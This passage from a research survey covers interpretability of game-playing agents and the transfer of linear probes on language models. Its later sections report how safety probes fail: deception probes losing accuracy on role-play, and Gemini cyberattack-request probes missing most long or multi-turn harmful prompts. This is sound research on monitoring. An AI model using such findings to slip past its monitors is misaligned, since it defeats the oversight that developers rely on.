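In Heist, another Procgen game, how strongly a feature is active matters as well as whether and where it is active. The agent has to collect up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, to open locks on the way to a gem. A master's student at the University of Cape Town trained a network with five convolutional layers on this game and looked for channels that each represented one target, but found that the same channels responded to all the keys and the gem, with a different average activation for each.

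The student then built a cross-shaped maze without locks, with a key or the gem in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it went for the blue key first in 93% of runs. It had kept the order that the locks required in training.

Adding a constant to every activation in a layer changed this choice. In a late convolutional layer, adding 4.8 made the agent take the green key first in 94% of runs, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key in 52%. In an earlier layer, adding only 0.3 made it take the red key in 75% of runs. The agent could still find its way around the maze. The student could not easily predict which constant would lead to which target, so the activations do not form a simple scale with one range for each target.

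This may happen partly because activations change as the game progresses. Strongly negative values mark areas the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects the keys. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over a game. Adding a positive constant at the start makes the activations look like those from a later stage, when the agent would already have the blue key. This fits the switch to green, but it does not explain why a negative constant leads to red.

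The student also clamped activations to zero in three arms of the maze throughout the run. The agent then went to the fourth arm every time, even though nothing blocked the others. It still avoided the clamped arms after the student swapped the objects, so this edit affected where the agent went rather than which object it looked for.

A single threshold, like the one for channel 121, would be misleading here because it would count activations that indicate different targets as the same "active" group. Measuring reliability would require separate counts for different levels of activation and stages of the game. The evidence also comes from one network, mostly at a single point in its training.

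### Activations outside the normal range

In other tests on the Heist network, the student raised single activations until the agent changed direction. Most of the successful edits set the activation above the 99.9th percentile of its channel's normal values, so the agent's response may not reflect how it behaves in an ordinary game. Clamping an activation to zero gives better evidence because zero is within the normal range.

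Setting a feature to a value outside its normal range can give misleading results. Suppose a feature f ranges from 0 to 10 in ordinary games, and a unit in the next layer adds max(0, f − 20) to the score of "up". The unit adds nothing in ordinary games, but if a researcher sets f to 30, it adds 10 and the mouse goes up. The researcher might conclude that the feature normally makes the mouse go up, although it has no effect on any move the mouse makes without intervention.

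Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call these unused connections hidden pathways. They also warn of dormant changes, which are edits that alter behaviour in situations the researcher did not test. Other unusual activations are harmless. If a change v to the original activation h satisfies W·v = 0 for the next layer's weights W, then W·(h + v) = W·h, and the later layers receive the same input as they would without the edit. Whether an unusual activation matters therefore depends on the claim the researcher wants to make.

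Copying values from real inputs can still produce an abnormal combination of activations. Suppose two activations always lie within a circle of radius r around their average. Measured from that average, one input might give (r, 0) and another (0, r). Combining the first activation from the first input with the second activation from the second input gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, at a distance of √2·r from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that trying enough combinations will produce points outside the normal values unless those values fill a box aligned with the axes.

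They also tested three common editing methods on language models. In each case, the edited activations differed more from natural ones than natural ones differed from each other. They note that this does not make the earlier conclusions wrong. As a first remedy, they added a training penalty for unnatural activations to one of the methods. This reduced the difference in a 7-billion-parameter language model without making the edits less accurate.

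By this standard, zeroing channel 121 is a fairly mild edit because the channel is often close to zero. Channel 7 is never close to zero, and Betley considers his test of 16 channels "not very good" for this reason. Resampling the eleven cheese channels uses only natural values, but they may indicate one cheese position while the other 117 channels indicate another, which would not happen in a real maze. Mini and colleagues chose the value 5.5 for channel 55 by testing which value steered the mouse best in one maze. Moving the real cheese avoids these problems, but it changes many channels at once, so it can't isolate the influence of one.

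### Sokoban channels in larger puzzles

In Sokoban, by contrast, channels seem to keep indicating the right direction in unfamiliar levels. The agent has to push boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found that a recurrent network forms plans in its activations and that editing these plans changes what the agent does.

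Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used linear probes to measure how activations influence moves. They trained these small models on the activations to predict which way a box or the agent would later move from a given square. They then changed the activations just enough to make a probe predict another direction, and checked whether the move changed accordingly.

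The box probe scored 86.4 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall, and the agent probe scored 72.3. The gap was much wider for edits based on the probes, which worked in 49.3% of cases for the box probe and 7.1% for the agent probe. When the team counted an edit as successful if any of the three other directions worked without obviously jamming a box, these figures rose to 82.5% and 20.7%. A probe can therefore predict moves fairly well from activations that hardly affect them.

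In the later study of the same network, Taufeeque and colleagues edited individual channels. In the path channels, a high activation on a square means that a box or the agent will later move from that square in the channel's direction. Edits worked in 86.3% of cases for box channels, 53.2% for agent channels, and 99.7% for channels that hold only the next move. According to the team, the probes scored lower because they also rely on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

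To test whether the agent needed the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what each channel had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current image. This kept the activations closer to normal than holding them at zero would have. Erasing 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

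The network had trained only on 10 by 10 levels, and its final layers could not accept any other size. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues replaced those layers with a small probe that predicts the next action. The network could then solve larger levels, including one of 13 by 17 squares, but it failed on some simple levels once they became large enough. It solved versions of one zigzag puzzle up to 15 by 15 squares and failed on all larger ones.

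In a 40 by 40 level, Taufeeque and colleagues found that activations in the box channels faded as the plan grew longer, so the plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 by 25 and another puzzle up to 40 by 40. Larger factors could help further but were unreliable. At 1.4, the plan in one 40 by 40 level got stuck in a loop and other activations changed chaotically.

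This failure differs from the one in the maze. The path channels become too weak over long distances, but strengthening them leads to correct play, which suggests that they still indicate the right directions. In the terms used for channel 121, their hit rate falls but their reliability may stay high. Strengthening channel 121 in the shifted mazes would push the mouse up more often in the many cases where "up" leads to the corner.

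The difference may arise because the network extends its plans one square at a time from the boxes and targets in the current level, and a step to the right leads to the neighbouring square in a puzzle of any size. But Taufeeque and colleagues did not count how often each channel indicated a correct push in larger levels. The larger levels also don't separate the target from a proxy.

The Sokoban network has a proxy for choosing the shortest path. It normally chooses shorter paths because their plans connect the box to the target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues gave it two partly completed plans, one for a 13-step path and one for a 7-step path. The network chose the longer path when both plans were two squares from completion, but the shorter path when the longer one had three squares left and the shorter one had two.

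## Varying the training data to see which features are learned

Editing activations shows how a trained network uses its features, but not why training produced them. To find out why, researchers train several networks that differ only in their training data and test them on the same unfamiliar inputs. If these networks differ more than networks trained repeatedly on the same data, the difference in training data caused the extra variation. Betley's counts for channel 121 cannot support a claim about the effect of training data, because they came from one network.

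Each comparison needs full training runs, which took Langosco and colleagues about 30 GPU hours each, so researchers often train only a few networks per condition. In most of these studies, researchers infer which feature drives the agent from its behaviour in test levels where two cues conflict, without looking for that feature inside the network.

### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. A share of just 2% greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. If these agents trained on the team's usual 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels.

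The end of the level still predicted the coin's position very well in that training set. But levels with the coin at the end reward going to the coin and going to the end equally, so only the other 2% push the agent towards one goal over the other, and that goal is always the coin. A small share of such levels can therefore be enough to teach the agent to go to the coin if training is long enough.

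An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. The team estimated how often by measuring how many coins an agent would collect if they were invisible. Even the agents that had only seen the coin at the end misgeneralized less often than this baseline, so the coin seems to have influenced them somewhat, as it did the network Koch and colleagues examined.

As the top-right region where the cheese was placed in training grew from size 1 to size 16, the agents did better in mazes with the cheese anywhere. But they kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the team found somewhat surprising.

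One possible reason is that the mouse can still head for the corner and look for the cheese only over the last few steps. If every square in a 5 by 5 region is equally likely to hold the cheese, the cheese is on average two rows and two columns from the corner. No training maze has the cheese far from the corner, whereas the 2% of CoinRun levels had coins anywhere the agent could reach. The CoinRun experiment thus varied how often the proxy failed, while the maze experiment mainly varied how far off it was. Since the games also differ, we can't tell how much of the contrast this explains.

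### More levels and more readable features

*Understanding RL Vision*, which blinded the CoinRun agent to buzzsaws, also varied the number of training levels, always with the coin at the end. It trained two networks for each number of levels and tested each network on 10,000 unseen levels. Two researchers then rated eight features per network on whether each feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its attribution to the value made sense. For example, a background object should not affect the value.

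The averages over both networks, and for the ratings over both researchers, were:

| Training levels | Success on unseen levels | Readable features |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

All the networks completed over 99% of their training levels, so those trained on few levels had learned them well. In a network trained on 100 levels, the value rose smoothly as the agent advanced. This suggests that the network had memorised how much time was left, and the features it used for this focused on irrelevant background objects.

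The team used these results to propose a diversity hypothesis, that features tend to be readable at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level. Without diversity, training does not favor general features over memorization. The team did not mean that diversity is always sufficient, because a feature must also be relevant to the task. CoinRun randomizes the layout of objects but uses only a handful of visual patterns, and the readable features were object detectors, which fits the hypothesis. But when the team also randomized the appearance of objects, one of their methods for visualizing features worked no better, so they suggested that the hypothesis may need refining.

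The ratings are much weaker evidence than the success rates. For networks trained on 100 levels, the ratings ranged from 3.75% to 52.5%. The researchers did not know how many levels each network had trained on, but could partly guess from how smoothly its value rose. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which could bias the result. They called the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven". The experiment varied only the number of levels, so it can't establish whether readable features help a network generalize or whether more varied training produces both.

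A readable coin detector also doesn't make an agent seek coins: the team's published network had one and still ran past moved coins.

### Choosing levels by regret

Placing the coin elsewhere in 2% of levels works only if the designer has thought of the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that look for useful levels automatically by estimating how much return the agent misses out on in each level (its regret).

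In their maze, reaching cheese d steps away gives a return of 0.999^(d − 1), which is 0.98 for cheese 20 steps away. A mouse that goes to the corner and never finds this cheese gets 0, so its regret is 0.98. If the cheese is in the corner, the same mouse has almost no regret. A method that keeps high-regret levels will therefore collect mazes with the cheese away from the corner, even if the method is given no information about the corner.

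The simpler of the two methods, robust prioritized level replay, keeps a buffer of the 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret. In about two thirds of its cycles, it draws new levels from the training distribution and estimates the agent's regret on them. In the rest, it trains the agent on levels from the buffer. The second method, ACCEL, also adds copies of levels it has just used, with twelve small random changes such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits did not move the cheese.

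The researchers compared both methods with random selection in three small grid games. In one, the proxy goal was to reach the top-left corner of the maze. In another, it was to reach a dish that usually held the cheese, and in the third, it was to collect keys, which the agent needed only to open chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels, in which pursuing the proxy goal reduces reward.

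When training levels were selected at random, agents pursued the proxy until levels that distinguish it from the true goal made up about 10% of training in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. The 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods prevented misgeneralization when these levels made up 1% of training. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every nonzero share the team tested, down to 0.001%.

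Longer training with random selection helped only a little. In the dish game, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after more than 200 million steps. When the share was lower, even 1.5 billion steps did not match the results of most regret-based methods after 200 million.

Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return, which the researchers could compute for these small games. A more practical estimate of regret uses the highest return the agent has obtained on the level instead. If the agent has never done well on a level, the estimated regret is too low and the level looks useless for training. In the key game, where chests were scarce in the distinguishing levels, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random selection.

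The methods also need a way to encounter distinguishing levels. When the training distribution contained none, ACCEL failed if its edits could not create them, but succeeded if its edits could move the cheese. The team also tested agents with the cheese in 122 different places, and some agents still did poorly in certain places even with distinguishing levels in the buffer.

Selecting the levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret did not work. An impossible level has a low return but zero regret. In the corner game, mazes with unreachable cheese made up about 80% of the buffer in most conditions, and the agents did not even learn to play ordinary levels well.

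Abdel Sadek and colleagues also varied the size of the cheese region in the distinguishing levels, up to the whole 13 by 13 maze. Agents trained by random selection did poorly at every size. Placing the cheese further from the corner evidently does not help if the agent sees such levels too rarely to learn from them. Some regret-based methods worked even with smaller regions, because they showed the agent these levels more often.

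### Copies of the proxy in the input

The agent in the dish game receives a stack of 15 by 15 grids of zeros and ones rather than a colour image. One grid shows the walls, one the mouse and one the cheese, and D identical grids show the dish. The researchers supplied these grids as input channels, unlike channel 121, which the maze network learned to compute.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used six copies of the dish grid in their main experiments, then varied the number. With only one copy, all methods were somewhat robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding copies made agents trained on randomly selected levels much more likely to misgeneralize, but had little effect on agents trained with the regret-based methods.

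A linear readout shows why copies might matter. Suppose each grid has its own weight, starting at zero. As long as the cheese is always on the dish, the weights for the cheese and the six copies of the dish receive the same gradient, so they grow at the same rate. The dish then supplies six sevenths of the score, although it carries no more information than the cheese. If the cheese and dish are later separated, the score for going to the dish will be six times the score for going to the cheese. The agent's network is deeper than a linear readout, so these proportions may not hold for it.

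The levels and rewards were the same for every number of copies, so only the input could have caused the difference. This result supports Langosco and colleagues' suggestion that agents learn proxies partly because proxies are easier to learn. It doesn't show how prominent a corner or a wall is to a network that has to find it among pixels.

### Preferences among coloured shapes

An agent may also learn several goals one after another. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* examines 298 agents in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. Each agent learned to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, and many then trained in a second stage with another object. Some also trained with a distractor, an object that gave no reward.

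The researchers tested the agents on pairs of objects in four colours and six shapes, which make 24 objects and 276 pairs. They ran every agent 100 times on each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any. The agents had not been trained to choose between most of these objects, so their choices could have been erratic.

To check, the researchers gave each object a score for each agent and modelled its choices as

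P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores identified the object that the agent reached more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding pairs whose rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. The agents' choices are thus mostly consistent with a single ranking. A detector that responds more strongly to some objects than to others could produce the same ranking without anything like a wish for red crosses.

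A feature's score is the average score of all objects with that colour or shape. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross continued to favour blue and diamond-shaped objects, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. On average, the agents with two training stages also continued to favour features from the first stage.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened that feature and taught the agent less about the new goal's other feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross favoured crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. When a new goal contained a feature the agent already pursued, the agent's reward sometimes didn't drop at the start of the second stage. This fits the earlier explanation that when a proxy already produces the right action, little error remains from which to learn another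 feature.

A general loss of the network's ability to learn is a less likely explanation. The researchers compared these agents with others whose first-stage goal had nothing in common with their second-stage goal. A general loss should have affected both groups, yet the new feature scored much lower in the group whose goals shared a feature.

### Predicting preferences from training history

The researchers also built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training goals alone. Each agent has a list w of ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. An object is a list φ of zeros and ones that marks its colour and shape, and its value to the agent is

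v = φ · S · w.

The matrix S is the same for all agents. It determines how quickly they learn to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects the others. The chance that an agent reaches an object when it is the only one in the maze is exp(v) / (1 + exp(v)). Simulated training raises the goal's value until it reaches 1/τ, where τ is another fitted number. Without a distractor, a completed stage changes w to

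w + (1/τ − φ · S · w) / ‖Sᵀφ‖² · Sᵀφ.

The numerator is the value the goal still lacks. The more of it earlier training has supplied, the less the new stage changes.

The fitted τ is 0.698, so training stops at a value of 1.43, or an 81% chance of reaching the goal. Putting the fitted S into the formula, and starting from w = 0 for simplicity, gives these values:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
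|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The last row has the same pattern as the real agents. The diamond keeps most of its value, red gains value, and the cross has little more than a third of the value it would have had without the first stage.

The model used 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents and predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs. Ignoring runs in which the agent reached neither object lowers this to 79.03%, which better measures how well the model predicts the choice between two objects. Both figures come from agents used to fit the model, but its average error rose by only about 1% on agents left out of the fitting. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, the model also predicted the behavior of agents with two stages much better than a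 uniform guess.

A version of the model that used only the last training goal was right about 71.69% of choices between two objects. A version that used both goals but not their order was right about 78.58%, almost as many as the full model, so the earlier training stage matters. Order had a large effect on some agents whose goals shared a feature, but it explains little of the overall variation.

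### Colour against shape

Two of these studies appear to disagree about which features agents prefer. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It followed colour and went for the gem in 89% of the 102 cases where it could reach the gem without passing through the line. The agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* tended to follow shape instead.

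Random variation between mazes does not explain the difference, since a 95% interval for the 89% runs from about 82% to 94%. But the experiments differ in almost every other respect:

| | Langosco and colleagues | *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* |
|---|---|---|
| Training goal | Yellow diagonal line | Cross, plus, diamond or ring in red, blue or black |
| Test | One pair of objects | 276 pairs |
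| Image | 64 by 64 pixels | 128 by 128 pixels |
| Maze | Up to 25 by 25 squares | 8 by 8 squares |
| Convolutional layers | 15 | 3 |
| Training | 200 million steps | 3 million steps per stage |

The size of objects in the image could matter a great deal. In the later study, every square of the maze is 16 pixels wide. In a 25 by 25 maze shown in an image 64 pixels wide, a square is only about 2.6 pixels wide, so a line and a gem may look much alike while yellow and red are still easy to tell apart. None of the studies tested this explanation.

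The preference for shape over colour also depends on the objects used, and is an average over the ones tested. The later study found that agents trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red and only weakly preferred diamonds. In the fitted model, crosses, pluses and rings have more effect on what agents learn than any colour, while diamonds have less than red or blue. Black, which is also the colour of the walls, has the least effect of any feature that was part of a training goal.

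The researchers link the preference for shape to earlier findings on convolutional networks. Those findings cannot fully explain it, because the agent that followed colour was also a convolutional network.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated the colour result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and evaluated them on over 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary.

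A screen makes yellow from red and green light, so a network that detects the original yellow line through the green channel would also respond to the yellow gem, but hardly to a red line. If it used the red channel instead, it would respond to both the gem and the red line. An apparent general preference for colour could therefore come from a detector that uses only one of the three colour values in each pixel.

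Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found that an agent's preference could change when they repeated the same training with a different random seed, which determines the agent's starting weights and other random parts of training. Langosco and colleagues report consistent behaviour across several seeds in each of their experiments, so the effect of the seed may depend on the environment. The later maze study trained each agent only once. Its averages over many agents should be fairly robust to differences between seeds, but the red-diamond agent's preference for red could be partly due to its seed.

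To separate these explanations, researchers could train both networks on both sets of objects, drawn at the same size in pixels, with several seeds for each combination. The images would be the cause if the networks favoured colour only when the objects were a few pixels wide. If only the deeper network favoured colour, and did so at every size, the cause would be the network or its training.

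## Probes of language models tested on new kinds of text

Comparing game-playing agents trained on different data requires training a new network for each condition. With a language model, researchers can leave the network unchanged and train only a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the model's activations. They can then test the probe on another kind of text to see whether the same activations still correspond to that property.

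### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer computes a vector of activations for every token. In a model with 8 billion parameters, this vector typically has about 4,000 numbers. To train a linear probe, researchers take a set of labelled texts, record the activations at one layer and combine each text's token vectors into a single vector x, for example by averaging them. They then fit weights w and an offset b so that the score

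s = w · x + b

is high for texts with the property and low for the others. The usual method is logistic regression, which adjusts w and b to make the training labels as probable as possible, with a penalty for large weights. The language model itself doesn't change. Probes can work with little data: Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used 450 prompts to train probes that tell unsafe requests from safe ones.

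A probe's weighted sum of activations is a feature in the same sense as a direction across channels. However, researchers supply the probe's readout, whereas the maze network learned its own readout for channel 121. The language model's later layers may not use the direction that the probe reads, so high probe accuracy is not by itself evidence that this direction influences the model's answers, as the agent probe for Sokoban showed.

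### Frozen and refitted probes

A frozen probe keeps the weights it learned from one kind of text when researchers apply it to another. A refitted probe has the same form, but learns new weights from labelled examples of the new text. Suppose that a probe predicts whether a model's answers to trivia questions are correct, and researchers then apply it to medical questions. The AUROC values in this table are invented:

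| | Frozen probe on trivia | Frozen probe on medicine | Refitted probe on medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe transfers | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| The relation has changed | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| No usable information found | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

If only the refitted probe works, the activations still contain information about correctness, but correct and incorrect medical answers differ along a different direction than trivia answers do. If neither probe works, the information may be missing or present in a form that a linear probe can't use.

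How much a frozen probe loses depends on how far the direction has turned. In a simple case, both classes form round, bell-shaped clouds of equal size, with their centres d standard deviations apart. The best linear probe then has an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the line between the centres turns by an angle θ and nothing else changes, the frozen probe has

AUROC = Φ(d · cos θ / √2).

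For d = 2, the frozen probe scores 0.92 with no rotation, 0.88 at 35°, 0.76 at 60° and 0.50 at 90°. Beyond 90°, it ranks incorrect answers above correct ones more than half the time. A refitted probe would score 0.92 at every angle.

Even if a refitted probe succeeds, the model may not represent correctness itself. If long medical answers are wrong more often, the probe could be detecting length. One check is to compare the probe with a classifier trained on the text alone. Tsatsos did this for unsafe requests, with a classifier that used short sequences of letters. On prompts designed so that alarming words occur in both classes, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the text classifier's. On prompts from other sources, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The probes therefore relied partly on whether a prompt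 sounded harmful.

### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict the quality of language models' answers. They tested them on four question-answering datasets and two summarisation datasets. Every probe in the main comparison had 1,800 training examples, so only the source of the examples varied. To test on TriviaQA, for instance, they trained probes on

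- TriviaQA itself,
- 200 examples from each of nine other datasets (leaving one dataset out),
- one other question-answering dataset, about medicine,
- three summarisation datasets, or
- one summarisation dataset.

Their measure discards the answers that a probe rates as least reliable and tracks how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one 0. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with small neural networks as probes:

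| Training examples | Short answers, middle layer | Short answers, last layer | Long answers, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Many datasets, test dataset left out | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

For short answers, the probability Llama assigned to its own answer scored 0.57 without any training. Only one probe-based method beat this on unfamiliar data. It combined a probe with that probability and scored 0.59 when the test dataset was left out of training.

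To show why the probes failed, Stacey and colleagues also fitted a heavily simplified linear regression. Its predictions had these rank correlations with the measured quality of the answers:

| Test dataset | Fitted on the same dataset | Frozen, test dataset left out | Frozen, different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| PubmedQA | 0.35 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

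The first column shows results for the refitted probe. The pattern is clearest on PubmedQA, which has long answers to medical research questions. A probe fitted on it works moderately well, while the frozen probes do slightly worse than guessing. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the information remains, but that its relation to the activations appears to change.

A frozen probe can fail even if another direction would have transferred. Llama has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so many sets of weights can fit the labels of 1,800 training examples equally well, as with the cheese and corner features. The fitting method then determines which weights the probe gets. In a smaller comparison on three datasets, linear probes were trained on one task and tested on another. Averaged over Llama and Gemma-2-9B, probes fitted with gradient descent scored 0.26, while those calculated with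 an exact formula scored 0.05.

The choice of layer and tokens also matters. On the same three datasets, probes on the middle and last layers scored 0.58 and 0.52 on familiar data, but 0.25 and −0.05 when trained on a different task. Averaging the activations over the whole answer instead of using its last token made almost no difference on familiar data (0.58 against 0.57), but raised the score from 0.09 to 0.25 when the probe was trained on a different task. A developer who tests only on familiar data would have little reason to prefer the more robust choice. More training data did not reliably help. With four times as many examples, the score of the middle-layer probe on Llama when trained on a different task rose only from 0.30 to 0.32, and with twice as many it fell to 0.17.

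The results for long answers also depend on how researchers judge answer quality. The main measure uses a model that checks each answer against a reference answer. When Stacey and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge instead, the same probe's score on PubmedQA rose from 0.04 to 0.32 with that dataset left out of training, but dropped from 0.19 to 0.06 with training on summarisation. Scores also varied by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across five random seeds for one dataset after training on a different task, so small differences between the designs mean little.

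Probes that grade language learners' writing showed a similar drop. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, used essays from nine collections in seven languages. Their measure is 1 if the predicted levels match the human grades perfectly and 0 if they match no better than chance. The average was 0.587 when the training data included essays from every collection, and 0.379 when it excluded the collection used for testing. The probes' lead over a model that used only the lengths of essays, sentences and words shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

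The researchers attribute the drop to cues specific to each collection, such as topic and language. Part of the drop could also come from the measure, because a high score is harder to reach when the grades vary little. In the Italian collection, only 2 of 806 essays are above the third of six levels. Refitting a probe on each collection separately would have shown how high a score was possible there.

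### Long prompts and long conversations

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained the probes on activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training prompts were short, and the harmful ones had fewer than 10,000 tokens. The researchers also made very long test prompts by placing requests before, after or between large amounts of computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

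| How the probe combines tokens | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Learned weighted average, long prompts added to training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Highest average over any 10 tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Highest single token | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |

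A readout that averages scores over all tokens can dilute the signal from a harmful request, even when the feature still detects it. Suppose that the 100 tokens of a harmful request score +5 each and all other tokens score −1. The average is +2 in a prompt of 200 tokens but −0.999 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, although the harmful tokens score the same in both.

Taking the highest score avoids the dilution but causes false alarms, because a few of a million harmless tokens will probably score high by chance. Averaging over 10 tokens at a time and then taking the highest average works much better. This probe, trained only on short prompts, performed nearly as well as the one trained on both short and long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train.

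These percentages depend on a threshold that the researchers chose using short prompts. The probe with the learned weighted average missed 87.88% of long harmful prompts but raised no false alarms on long harmless ones, so a lower threshold might have caught more of the harmful prompts. An AUROC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold, would help show whether the choice of threshold caused the misses.

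Conversations whose harmful aim becomes clear only over several turns were also difficult to detect. The same probe missed 35.91% of them, and the probe that averages over 10 tokens missed 26.25%. The training data already included such conversations, so unfamiliar input doesn't fully explain these misses. The conversations may be harder to judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when asked to classify the text directly, missed 13.51% of them, compared with 8.58% of the short harmful prompts.

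### When frozen probes keep working

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) reports results more favourable to frozen probes. Each prompt contains eight nouns paired with eight action words, some distracting text, and then a question about which action word goes with one of the nouns. A linear probe predicts the right word from the activations at the end of the prompt. When a model answered wrongly, the probe still predicted the right word in 32.1% of cases on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight.

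The researchers used disagreement between probe and model to detect errors. If p is the probe's confidence in its own prediction, then

score = +p if the model gives the same word, −p if it gives another.

A low score indicates a probable error. The probes stayed frozen while one thing about the prompts changed at a time: the nouns and action words, the distracting prose, or the amount of distraction. Across these three shifts, the score's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones averaged 0.100 higher than that of the model's own confidence (95% interval 0.065 to 0.136). The score outperformed confidence for all six models under every shift. Its average advantage on the original kind of prompt was 0.120, so most of the advantage remained under the shifts.

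When two things changed at once, the average advantage fell to about 0.07. The advantage of one of the six models, OLMoE-1B-7B, fell below zero, though it had been only 0.018 on the original prompts.

The 0.100 is a margin between two scores, so it would not have changed if a shift had made both the probe and the model's confidence worse by the same amount. Without refitted probes for comparison, we also can't tell how much worse the frozen ones became. The advantage comes from comparing the probe with the model's answer. In the main experiment with 16 models, the probe's confidence alone was not measurably better than the model's. It is unclear how a probe that chooses from a fixed list of action words deals with new ones, so the other two shifts, with average advantages of 0.104 and 0.086, are easier to interpret.

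These shifts may have been mild because the task, prompt layout and answer position stayed the same. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained deception probes on pairs of identical assistant replies, where only the preceding instruction indicated whether the assistant was honest or deceptive. The best probe's AUROC was 0.992 on new scenarios that also had identical replies, but 0.706 on role-play scenarios where the honest and deceptive replies were worded differently.

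That comparison supports the idea that format matters, but the first set of scenarios has only 54 examples, and the two sets differ in more than format. Model size may also matter. Bajwa and Poesio note that an earlier study's probe reached 0.964 on the same role-play scenarios with a 70-billion-parameter model.

In an even milder case, the text stays the same and the model changes. Tsatsos applied frozen probes to successors that developers had made by training the original models further. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on the same prompts changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A turn of that size would also have little effect in the simple geometric case, where only the turn matters. For one of the two kinds of successor, he calculated that the probes would have kept 82% to 86% of the separation between the classes in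 that case, but they kept 88% to 98%. He suggests that the direction turned partly towards activations that hardly vary between prompts.

Stacey and colleagues changed topic, answer length, difficulty and often the task together, and they acknowledge that their design can't separate the effects of these factors. A more informative experiment would change only one factor, for example by asking the same questions but requiring short answers in one set and long answers in the other. Refitting the probe on each set would show whether the change in length had removed the information from the activations or only changed how they represent it.

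### Steering vectors on new prompts

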